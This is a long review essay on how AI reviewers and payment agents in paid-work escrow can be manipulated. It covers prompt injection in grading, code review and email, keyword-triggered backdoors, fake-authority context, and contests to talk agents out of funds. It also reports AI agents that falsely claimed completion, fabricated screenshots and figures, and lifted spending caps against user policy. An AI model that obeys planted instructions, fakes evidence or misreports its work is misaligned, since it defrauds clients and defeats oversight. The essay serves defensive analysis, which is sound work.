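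Li and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about automated grading, finding that injections raised the grade in 56.9 percent of cases on average. They tested five graders (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models) on 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They assumed a student who knew neither the questions nor the rubric and had one attempt, so the same injection had to work on any answer.

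Li and colleagues counted any increase in a grade as a success, however small, so that average success rate is not the share of failing answers that passed. The average also combines models that responded very differently. On one set of questions, handwritten commands raised almost every grade from GPT-5 mini and every grade from the small Llama 3.1. The commands raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades less than 10 percent of the time on each of the four sets, and on one set they lowered its grades overall.

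Sonnet 4.6 was much less resistant to false context. For this attack, Li and colleagues preceded the student's answer with 32 invented grading examples, each of which gave an answer full marks regardless of its quality. The examples contained no command to ignore anything. They raised Sonnet's grades in 20 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the set of questions. Operators often include real graded examples in the prompt to show the model what a good answer looks like, and the fake ones exploit the same tendency to learn from examples.

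### Instructions in other languages

A reviewer working in English might ignore instructions in Swahili, or it might obey them more readily because its safety training was mostly in English. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested eight languages on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. The models judged how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers counted how often the models rated it higher than human assessors had.

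| Injected instruction | GPT-OSS-20B overrated | Qwen3-32B overrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |

Instructions in English worked by far the best against GPT-OSS, while those in Thai, Irish and Swahili had no useful effect. Qwen3 was vulnerable in all eight languages, and Russian worked better than English. (Vo and colleagues also give slightly lower baselines, 19 and 23 percent, which don't change the pattern.) Translation therefore seems mainly useful for evading filters that look for English phrases, and it often makes the attack less effective. It may not weaken attacks on models that handle more languages well. The task was also very different from reviewing paid work, because a search passage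 is short and judging its relevance is simpler than judging whether a report meets a contract.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

The tests above support limited optimism, because a crude command that fooled most models in 2024 has little effect on several of the better models from late 2025 and 2026. Older headline figures may therefore not apply to current models. In April 2025, for example, Maloyan and Namiot reported a peak success rate of 73.8 percent for attacks on models acting as judges, but developers have since replaced those models several times.

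But the result depends heavily on the text of the injection. Zhao and colleagues tested 12 injections, some of them disguised, on 1,136 scientific papers and counted a success when the overall score rose by at least one point out of ten. The injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 80 percent of cases, more often than against GPT-4o or any of the open models tested. In the Wharton test, injections had barely affected Opus 4.5, which is from the same developer. The two experiments differ in the model, the injections, the papers and the scoring, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. Operators should be wary of assuming that all of a developer's models are safe because one of them did well in one test.

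Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better. Their comparison gives some support to this. Attackers had their lowest success rate, 46 percent, against the weakest performer, a small DeepSeek model, partly because it often failed to produce a usable review. In the Wharton results, however, the smallest model was the most vulnerable. Capability probably helps a model both to carry out an injected instruction and to recognise it as illegitimate, and which effect is larger may depend on how the developer trained it.

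The effect of hidden instructions also depends on the software around the model. In tests of *RubricReviewer* (2026), a system that splits a review into many small judgements, one fixed command raised the system's average rating by only 0.02 points. The same command raised the ratings of other AI review systems by 0.10 to 1.03 points.

Liu and colleagues have the most relevant evidence for paid work, because their tasks include code review, where the model reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to approve it. They compared familiar commands with a form of false context in which the injected text claims to come from someone in authority, such as a senior engineer. GPT-4.1 approved 27 percent of the changes without any injection, between 30 and 41 percent with the commands, and 86 percent with the false authority. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 27 percent, at most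 34 percent, and 89 percent, so a test that used only the commands would have made both models look fairly safe.

When repeated on GPT-5.6, a model from 2026, the false-authority attack produced the attacker's desired result in 61 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent without an injection. These figures are averages over code review, paper review, résumé screening and email summaries, so they don't show how code review did on its own. Still, this is the strongest evidence here that recent models are still vulnerable, since the attack uses an ordinary written message and needs no technical skill beyond knowing whom to impersonate.

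All of these injections were finalized before the reviewer saw them, or at least before the final test. A determined attacker can instead keep revising an injection based on the results. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind automated this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, using 16 cooperating AI agents to search for an injection that worked, with up to 320 attempts per case. The attacks eventually succeeded in about a third of cases against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, and in nearly all cases against the open models. Within the first 150 attempts, Argon resisted the attacks in at least 96 percent of cases when the attacker was a weaker model, but in only 87 percent when the attacker was also Argon, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as reviewers.

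Kurakin and colleagues tested agents that use software tools, with outside protections switched off, and the injection had to trigger a specific action unrelated to the user's task, so their results don't translate into a rate of false approvals. A reviewer may be easier to manipulate, because "pass" is a routine answer that needs only a plausible reason, whereas an unrelated action is conspicuous. But clear criteria may make a reviewer harder to divert, because they give it a definite task.

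The value of repeated attempts and feedback does carry over. Li and colleagues also had a language model refine its injections automatically, and these did worse than the handwritten ones. They attribute this to the feedback, which consisted only of numerical grades, with no explanation of why an attempt had failed. Some marketplaces, such as Topcoder, give written feedback between attempts. ERC-8183 allows only one attempt per deposit, though the worker could still test injections on a similar model first.

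AgentTrust, the escrow service on the XRP Ledger, gives detailed feedback, allows repeated attempts, and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most easily swayed of the five commercial models that Sahoo and colleagues compared. At the service's price for separate verdicts, making as many attempts as Kurakin and colleagues allowed their agents would cost 32 XRP, and the client would not see any of them.

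## Poor work that passes without hidden instructions

A worker can get a bad pump report approved without addressing any text to the AI reviewer. The report can look more thorough than it is, describe checks that nobody ran, cite pages that don't exist, or meet every listed requirement and still be useless to the client. The reviewer can therefore approve bad work while following only its operator's instructions.

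### Answers with almost nothing in them

Early model judges sometimes approved work that had nothing to do with the task. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking in which a language model picks the better of two answers, the null model had a win rate of 86.5 percent. Other irrelevant text might not have done as well.

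Zhao, Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness by accident (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They were training a model with rewards from a judge that compared each answer with a reference solution. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Solution", because the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tried ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted a single colon as a correct answer in up to 35 percent of cases, and two large open models accepted "Thought process:" in roughly 60 to 90 percent.

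These judges were given the right answer, so they didn't lack information. They resisted much better when the researchers removed the question from the prompt, but an escrow reviewer can't use this fix because it needs the client's request to assess the work.

Better models and targeted training have largely solved the problem. On one set of questions from many subjects, GPT-4o accepted the ten responses 10.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 percent for OpenAI's o1 and 0.7 percent for Claude 4. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also retrained two open models on 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 solutions cut to their first sentence and labelled as wrong. False approvals fell to nearly zero, although the larger retrained model still accepted a single comma about 5 percent of the time on one set. A dishonest worker today would probably have to submit something that at least resembles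 a report.

### Length, tone and claimed authority

Suppose a worker spreads three paragraphs of findings for a market analysis over thirty pages, with a summary, charts and a long list of references. This would have helped more with older AI judges than with current ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed judges pairs of answers, one better than the other, and then added something irrelevant to one answer. They tested two older models, five from 2026 (including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text.

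The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often a judge chose the weaker answer after the researchers had dressed it up.

| Added to the weaker answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 models (median) | Decision models (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | +13 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Invented citation | +12 | −13 | −22 | −14 |
| Claim that most people prefer it | +17 | 0 | +7 | +15 |

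GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and invented citations, but these now either don't help or backfire. The 2026 models seem to penalize padding, since they chose the better answer 12 points less often when the researchers padded it. The table can't show this because it covers padding of the weaker answer, which these models rarely chose even before it was padded. The penalty could hurt honest workers who write at length.

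Claiming majority support still helps a little with the 2026 models and more with the decision models. The decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much per judgement, and an escrow needs only a pass or a fail, so operators will be tempted to use them. All of these tests compared answers, but an escrow reviewer usually sees only one submission. Padding may be harder to notice without a concise answer beside it.

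Other measurements of length bias vary so much that an operator has to test the specific model it uses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama preferred answers expanded with filler, while Claude preferred the shorter versions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured a bias of 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for much stronger ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on one benchmark, but warned against assuming the same for other tasks. The three papers define the bias differently, so only its direction can be compared across them.

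Claimed expertise can sway even an AI judge that checks the work itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The sentence overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts that a judge had got right. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10 percent. In most cases where the two Claude judges switched from a right verdict to a wrong one, they investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

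The 40 percent figure overstates the danger for an escrow. The researchers got it by putting the sentence in the judge's instructions, where a worker normally can't write. The sentence had about half the effect when they put it in the record of the work. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was also easier to get good work rejected than bad work approved. The exception was a set of software repairs, so paid programming may be the most exposed. Operators who copy a worker's covering note into the reviewer's instructions would be putting it where it could have more influence.

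### Claims about the work in place of the work

A client pays 300 dollars for a repair to an online shop's checkout. The worker uploads the changed code with a note saying that all 48 tests pass. If the reviewer can't run the tests, the note is its only evidence that they pass.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how far such statements can mislead a judge that also has other evidence. It used 800 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, each with screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning. In one recording, the agent had to book a hotel from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. After they changed its reasoning to claim that the system had confirmed the correct date, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success, even though the screenshots were the same.

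Invented progress of this kind raised the rate of false approvals by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and the small open model GLM-4.1V. Confident wording that added no new claims raised it by 5 to 10 points. The rate rose less for judges that were better at interpreting images, but o4-mini's still rose by 7.5 points, more than doubling, when the text blamed imaginary faults in the website. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But these judges could have checked the claims against the screenshots, which a reviewer that sees only the worker's note cannot do.

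False reports of success also come from workers who don't intend to deceive anyone. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined coding agents' final reports on building or improving other agents. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. One agent reported that its web-research tool was complete and that all citations resolved, one round after a judge had told it that none matched. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked claims that a fix had been applied and found no fix for 40 percent of those about code, though the whole sample was only ten claims.

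A worker who delegates the checkout repair to an AI agent may therefore pass on the agent's claim that "all 48 tests pass" in good faith. The delivered program can also output false statements about its own actions. In a part of AgentSWE where agents modified existing software, 33 agents delivered a result, and 13 of their programs output at least one statement about their own actions that conflicted with the logs or files.

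### Fabricated evidence

Asking for proof helps only if the worker can't fake it. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 114 tasks that required both operating desktop programs and editing files or code. One judge saw only the deliverables, which often included screenshots. Another also examined the logs and the sequence of actions. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 53.5 percent with the first judge and 33.3 percent with the second, more than a third lower.

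The agents had drawn fake screenshots, made up performance figures that they should have measured, and presented several crops of one image as different images. Their instructions forbade this and allowed them to report an item as skipped. Some runs lost their pass without any fabrication, because the second judge also marked agents down for how they had worked, which might not matter to a client who only wants the finished file. Still, among 1,735 failed runs by three leading models, a synthetic image was the main fault in 17.6 percent.

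A correct result can also hide broken rules. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded in 79 percent of simulated retail-service tasks when judged by outcome alone, but in 58 percent when the test also required acceptable procedure. A Mistral model fell from 68 to 16 percent. If a client pays for refunds handled according to company policy, a list of completed refunds is poor evidence that the worker followed the policy.

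The nine invented suppliers in the pump report could pass for a simpler reason, which is that the reviewer may have no way to check them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a verdict may depend on facts found neither in the supplied text nor in what the model already knows. A reviewer that can't open a link has to judge the supplier by how plausible the name and address look. A reviewer that can open the link may still misjudge what it finds. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models that check citations accepted claims the quoted passage did not support.

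Small falsehoods are particularly hard to spot. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an error that it says even people would probably have missed. An agent read a paper reporting an improvement of 2.8 percent, then wrote 6.2 percent in its answer. An automated verifier caught the error because it had the page the agent had seen. One wrong price in a list of twenty would be similarly hard to spot.

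Approval of physical jobs depends even more on evidence the worker supplies. Someone hired through RentAHuman to clear out a storage room could photograph the cluttered room and have an image model remove the boxes. The closest documented cases concern refunds. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) recounts news reports of customers who allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, while the platforms said they could not tell whether AI had generated the images. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) extends the warning to receipts, invoices and screenshots, and recommends checking a picture of a bank transfer against the ledger, which the person who sent the picture doesn't control.

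### Satisfying the rubric and failing the client

Many reviewers score a submission against a rubric, a list of points that each carry a weight. If w_j is the weight of point j, and c_j is 1 when the submission covers that point and 0 when it doesn't, the usual score is

R = (sum of w_j × c_j) / (sum of w_j).

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) explains that a submission can score highly on R, the share of the desired content that is present, and still contain a lot of poor material. The paper adds a second measure, P, the share of the submission's content that is both necessary and correct, and combines the two in a weighted harmonic mean. Suppose a pump report covers every point but half of its statements are wrong or irrelevant. Then R = 1 and P = 0.5, and with equal weights the combined score is 2RP/(R + P), or about 0.67. To measure P, the reviewer has to know which statements are correct,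 which is the harder part of the job.

The best evidence on rubric-fitting comes from training, where a model answers repeatedly and learns whatever the rubric rewards. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with a rubric preferred the model after such training, while judges without one preferred the original model. The trained model improved mostly in completeness and in including required items. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which models learned to fool graders by adding long evaluations of their own answers. A covering note that ticks off every acceptance criterion could have a similar effect. These results don't measure how often paid work passes this way, but they indicate which kinds of criteria are easiest to exploit.

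A rubric can even penalise honesty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one example, a response that falsely gave a probability of exactly 0.0 percent scored 64 points higher than the response stating that the answer was unknown. This is only one case, but the same thing could easily happen with the pump report. If the rubric requires a price for each supplier, an invented price scores higher than "price available only on request", even if the latter is true.

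Visible tests have the same weakness. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a program that a benchmark rewarded even though it violated the acceptance condition stated in the task. A client might order a shipping calculator and supply ten sample addresses with the correct charges as tests. A worker could write a program that only looks up those ten charges, which would pass the tests but fail on any other address.

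Whether this counts as a false approval depends on what the client and the worker agreed. If they agreed on a calculator for every address in the country, and the operator used the ten samples as a shortcut, the reviewer has approved work that doesn't meet the criteria, and a better model would help. If the agreement mentioned only the ten samples, the approval is correct but the client has paid for something useless, and only better criteria would help.

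### Defects that the tests never trigger

A reviewer of delivered software often runs it on some inputs and judges the results. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called DIB-Bench to study what this can miss. They built AI agents and tampered with one component at a time, such as the underlying model, its instructions, its tools or the step that edits its final text. Each version answered 120 synthetic tasks per run, for a total of 7,560 answers. The table shows the percentage of answers each scorer accepted.

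| Scorer | Untampered agents | Tampered agents | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6 | 88.6 | 9.0 |
| Strict rules | 85.4 | 73.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9 | 89.3 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7 | 94.1 | 5.6 |

The figures support a weaker claim than Su and colleagues' conclusion that stronger evaluators are worse at noticing tampering. GPT-5-nano accepted more answers from the untampered agents too, so part of the rise from 88.6 to 94.1 percent is general leniency. It was still worse than the standard rules at telling the two groups apart, but it is one small commercial model, and the tasks were artificial. Many of the tampered agents' answers were correct, and accepting those is a mistake only if the client cares how the software produced them.

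A client who orders a chatbot built on a particular model may be paying for that model, and a worker could save money by installing a smaller one. When the researchers replaced a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 7-billion-parameter one, all of the answers passed under the standard rules.

A defect that has no effect during the tests is a more serious problem. In another experiment, the researchers added a harmful instruction that took effect only when a certain word appeared in the input. On ordinary tasks, the altered agent made exactly the same decisions as the original. On 58 inputs that contained the word, 81 percent of its responses were harmful. With two other models, 48 and 100 percent were harmful.

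By the accompanying theorem, more testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Let A be the sound program and B the defective one. Let ε be the average difference between their outputs on the inputs used for testing, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose a reviewer runs N tests, drawn at random from those inputs, and then decides whether to raise an alarm. The probability of an alarm can be at most N × ε higher for B than for A. If the defect changes the output on one test input in a thousand, the gap after 20 tests is at most 2 percentage points. Enough tests will reveal the difference if ε is above zero, but if ε is zero, the gap stays at zero no matter how many tests the reviewer runs or how capable it is.

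Suppose a client buys checkout software that charges nothing when a customer enters a discount code known only to the worker. The reviewer could test ten thousand ordinary orders without finding the fault. An honest mistake that appears only on 29 February would also go unnoticed if no test used that date.

The theorem applies only to reviewers that look at outputs. A reviewer that reads the source code might notice the odd discount code, but it can't read the source if the worker delivers a compiled program or access to a hosted service. Su and colleagues recommend recording a hash of every component. That would show whether the worker had replaced the software after the review, but it wouldn't reveal a defect present from the start, because the hash would not change.

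### Good presentation, manipulation and the limits of filters

Honest workers also write summaries, format tables and explain how they have met each requirement. Sun and colleagues offer a useful test called persuasion robustness, under which messages that convey the same facts should lead to the same verdict. An operator can check this by submitting the same work twice, once with a plain note and once with a polished one. If the verdict changes, the reviewer has a weakness, but a worker who writes well hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

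A better guide to the worker's conduct is whether the submission misstates the facts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) classifies reports by agents that had not read all the files they were given to review. It separates agents that falsely claimed to have read everything from those that did not mention the gap and those that admitted it. In the checkout repair, a worker who ran 30 of the 48 tests is manipulating the review if they knowingly report 48, but not if they report 30. If the worker doesn't mention that the other 18 were not run, the case is harder to judge, and it depends on whether the agreement required a full account.

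Tailoring work to the rubric is even harder to classify, because the client publishes the criteria so that workers will meet them. Storing the ten shipping charges is clearly dishonest if the worker knows the client needs a general calculator, but choosing the twenty suppliers that are easiest to document may just be efficient. A marketplace can refuse payment for a false statement without proving intent, but it would need much more evidence to label the worker a cheat, especially when an AI agent may have written the statement.

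Filters for injected text don't help here. They look for commands, text addressed to the model, or text hidden from human readers, and "all 48 tests pass" is none of these. An honest worker and a dishonest one can write the same sentence, so a filter that reads only the sentence can't tell them apart. Asking a model to look for anything suspicious did no better in DIB-Bench, where GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0 percent of outputs from untampered agents and 52.6 percent of outputs from agents with altered instructions. Someone other than the worker has to run the 48 tests to find out whether they pass.

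## Reviewers that can move money themselves

The operator of a paying reviewer gives the model a payment tool, and the model fills in the recipient and amount after reading the submission. A crafted submission can therefore affect who is paid, how much and when, as well as the verdict. If the model can also change its own settings, the attacker can target the spending limit too.

### What a submission can change

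An outsider would mainly try to change who gets paid. They might write on a quoted web page that the worker's account has changed. Workers do change accounts, and the reviewer can't tell from the submission alone whether this one has. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) built test scenarios of this kind for agents with cryptocurrency wallets. In some, the agent pays an invoice to the attacker or to an address that looks like the right one. In others, it includes a small transfer to the attacker in an otherwise legitimate batch of transactions, where it would be easy to miss because the user intended all the others.

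A dishonest worker may care more about the amount, and could claim in a covering note that the client agreed to 650 dollars for faster delivery. A subtler approach is to change the timing. If the client pays in two instalments, the worker might get the reviewer to release both at once, before the missing sources arrive. The total would be correct, but the client would have nothing left to withhold.

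A spending limit protects against large losses only if the agent can't raise it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of the ten frontier models they tested bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps when the models could also complete a confirmation step meant for the user, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). If a reviewer has that kind of access, an attacker can use a submission to try to get the limit raised.

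### From the submission to the signature

Payment systems for agents rely heavily on digital signatures, which protect the end of the process much better than the beginning.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the wallet's signature does |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the submission | It takes the worker's text for an instruction or an agreed fact | Nothing |
| The model chooses an action | It pays when it should reject the work or wait | Nothing |
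| The model calls the payment tool | It enters the wrong recipient or amount | Nothing |
| The tool prepares the transaction | Faulty or malicious software changes the details | Nothing |
| The wallet signs | It signs whatever it receives | Fixes the details and shows which key approved them |
| The network executes the payment | Conditions have changed since the last check | Prevents changes to the signed details, but not to the conditions |

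Mao and colleagues treat the fourth step as a separate attack path, in which a tool alters the transaction after the model has finished reasoning. A better model would not help, because the model may already have done everything right.

How much a manipulated reviewer can steal depends largely on who signs the payment and when. Suppose the client signs an order for "at most 500 dollars, to this worker" before the work starts, and the payment software checks every transfer against that order. A transfer of 5,000 dollars, or any transfer to a stranger, would fail, however persuasive the submission was. If only the agent's wallet signs, at the end, a manipulated payment is as valid as any other. Under either arrangement, the reviewer could still pay the right worker exactly 500 dollars for a report with nine invented suppliers.

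Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built around signatures of this kind. The user signs three documents, called mandates, which cover the intended purchase, the cart and the payment. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to build a shopping agent that follows the protocol, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They then hid instructions in one product's description. Without the instructions, the agent's ranking followed the request in nine of ten trials and was slightly erratic in the other. With them, the agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials, and in six of those the choice clearly contradicted the request.

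The manipulation happened before anyone signed, so every mandate that followed could be valid. But the experiment measured rankings, not payments. In the version of AP2 that Debi and colleagues tested, the user still has to approve the cart and authorise the payment, and might notice the wrong shoes. A reviewer that pays without human involvement lacks that check. The experiment also used only one request, one fairly old model and ten trials per condition.

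In a second test, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' stored details. The agent revealed them in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more. A reviewer that can look up every worker's payment details could leak them the same way without moving any money, and the signatures would again be irrelevant.

The problem in the last row of the table mainly affects blockchain payments. Software often checks a transaction just before signing, for example by simulating it, but the transaction executes a little later. Ghosh calls the change between the check and the execution "state drift". In one scenario, the agent pays in a token whose owner can charge a fee on transfers. The fee is zero during the check, and the owner raises it to between 30 and 90 percent before the payment goes through. A worker owed 500 dollars would then receive at most 350.

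In Ghosh's 50 drift scenarios, a guard that only simulated each transaction missed every attack, and a fixed list of permitted contracts and recipients missed 40. A language model reviewing transactions was more likely to approve a drift attack when it was shown the clean simulation. Ghosh designed the scenarios to expose this weakness, so these rates don't show how common it is. A direct payment in an established dollar token leaves much less room for such attacks.

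### Contests to talk an agent out of its money

The best-known early demonstration was a November 2024 game in which the public tried to talk Freysa, an AI agent, into handing over a pot of cryptocurrency it controlled. Its makers told it never to send the money and that nothing could change this rule. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won $47,316.05. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 percent more than the one before, so by that formula the winning message cost roughly $420. Most of the fees went into the pot.

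Other players had posed as security auditors or appealed to trust between humans and machines. The winner instead got Freysa to treat its function for approving outgoing transfers as one for accepting incoming money, then offered a donation of 100 dollars. Accepting a donation didn't break the rule against sending money, so the agent called the function, and its code paid out the pot.

In Freysa, the rule and the model's understanding of the tool both existed only as words in the prompt, so a player could change how the model understood the tool without changing the rule. The operator of a paying reviewer could make the same mistake. Freysa was a game, though, and its players had permission to try to take the money, so it doesn't count as a theft. The model behind it is also now at least two years old.

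A larger contest gives a better idea of how recent models behave. Between March and August 2026, APort Technologies ran a simulated bank and offered a $6,500 prize pool to people who tried to make the bank's payment agent break its rules. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Three of the contest's five levels allowed payments only to certain recipients. When only the model could stop a transfer, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs at these levels, or about one in 550.

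That is a low rate, but a determined attacker might do better. The contestants had written their attacks against a bank with an outside check on every transfer, so they had no chance to refine them on the unprotected models. The successes also came from a small share of the attacks, with only 73 of the 2,809 at these levels working on any model. At one level, when Uchibeke replayed whole conversations instead of only the final message, a group of attempts that used forged receipts produced 111 of the 113 forbidden payments. This is worrying because a reviewer of paid work sees receipts and other supporting documents all the time.

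The models were much readier to pay an approved recipient. At the level that also required an audit code, 79 percent of runs included a payment request, and 809 of the 1,293 attacks led all 14 models to pay the one recipient on the list. Some of these payments may have been proper, since the instructions allowed documented transfers to that recipient, and Uchibeke does not count them as failures. In an escrow, however, the dishonest worker usually is the approved recipient. A program that compared each transfer with the policy reduced forbidden payments to zero in 69,297 runs, while about 25,000 permitted payments still went through. It would not have caught a false approval. (Uchibeke works for APort, which developed the check.)

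At another level, no payments were allowed, but the prompt told the model to call the payment tool anyway and said a guard would intercept the transfer. Without the guard, 24 percent of runs ended in a payment, mostly to the bank's own addresses. The prompt had ordered the call, so this rate doesn't measure persuasion. But a marketplace could have the same problem if it tells its reviewer that a later fraud check will catch mistakes and someone then switches that check off.

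### Attempts outside the laboratory

In early July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two sets of websites with hidden instructions for AI agents. According to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, one site imitated the documentation of a software library. The attackers used off-screen text to tell the agent that it had to buy a three-dollar licence to fix an error, and they supplied a card payment link and code for a cryptocurrency transfer. They also packed the page with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches. A reviewer testing a delivered program could plausibly reach such a page while looking up a missing library, even if the worker had no connection to the page.

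The website was a real attempt, but there is no confirmed loss. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* notes that the attackers' wallet had received payments, though none for the small sum the site requested. Zscaler suspects that the attackers had used the wallet in earlier attacks. The page also asked human visitors to pay, so a payment of the requested amount wouldn't have proved that an agent had sent it. The only agent payments that Zscaler describes took place in its own tests. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to these websites, but an AI generated that summary.

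For those tests, Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool and ran it on 26 models. Four of them paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. AgentTrust also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for its verdicts, although AgentTrust's own software makes the payment. No real money was at risk in the tests. The agent had no spending limit and only a general instruction to help developers with coding problems. An agent with a strict payment policy might have refused more often.

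A spending limit might not have helped much in this case. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have deliberately kept the sums between one and five dollars to stay within what agents can typically spend. The researchers linked the same attackers to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. A paying reviewer that handles thousands of jobs could lose a significant sum through payments too small to attract attention.

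The second website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. This test did not require agents to make a payment. When Zscaler gave the models the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without it, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. A reviewer has much the same problem when deciding whether a supplier or payee is genuine, and its answer may depend on whether it has a reliable record for comparison.

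The other well-described attempt came by email. On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security, an email protection company, observed a campaign of fake invoices for around 88,000 dollars each. Trent's *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (2026) explains that the senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target companies and wrote mostly to financial controllers. They invented earlier replies to make the thread look established and offered a ten percent discount that was about to expire. These tactics are ordinary invoice fraud, but the emails also contained something new, an invisible instruction to any AI agent reading the mailbox.

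That instruction was to forward the email, with the invoice attached, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target company, not to make a payment. If an agent did so, the invoice might enter the queue for payment, and the next person or model to handle it would see a message forwarded from a colleague's mailbox. An operator who protects only the payment tool could miss this, because forwarding an invoice looks harmless.

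When Sublime tested several models on the hidden text, some never mentioned it, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent doesn't mention any real company where an agent forwarded the email, or any company that paid. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* distinguishes injections that make an agent act from those that make a filter classify a malicious email as safe. An attacker could use either against a reviewer that can pay, by asking for the transfer directly or by getting bad work approved so that the reviewer pays as usual.

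### Confirmed losses, and the missing escrow case

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts an attack involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token that gave Grok wider permissions, then got Grok to decode a message containing a payment instruction. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, which sent the attacker three billion tokens worth about $150,000.

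This attack combines several of the weaknesses above. The attacker raised the agent's permissions by giving it something, and no one had thought to treat receiving a gift as a security risk. The request to decode a message was harmless in itself. Bankrbot then received the instruction from an account with the right permissions and could not detect that it originated with someone else. Marketplaces where one model reviews the work and another pays for it could have the same problem if the second model accepts whatever text the first passes on.

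A larger loss probably involved no manipulation. An agent called Lobstar Wilde, reportedly by mistake, sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about 450,000 dollars by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about 320 dollars' worth of another cryptocurrency. The request prompted the transfer, but nothing suggests that its wording caused the agent to send about 1,400 times too much. Whether the agent was manipulated matters less to an operator than to someone counting attacks, since a cap that the agent couldn't change would have limited the loss either way.

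Neither case involved an escrow or an agent judging work. None of these reports documents a theft from an escrow in which an AI reviewer approved the work, and Mao and colleagues cite no such theft in their April 2026 review of agentic commerce. This may be because there has been little escrowed money to steal so far. According to the review, the proposal for ERC-8183 pointed to more than three million dollars in transactions between agents that had used no escrow or verification.

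The lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for theft from a wallet, which is obvious to the owner. When someone fools an escrow reviewer, the payment record looks normal, and a client who opens the file will probably conclude that the reviewer made a mistake or that the worker was careless.

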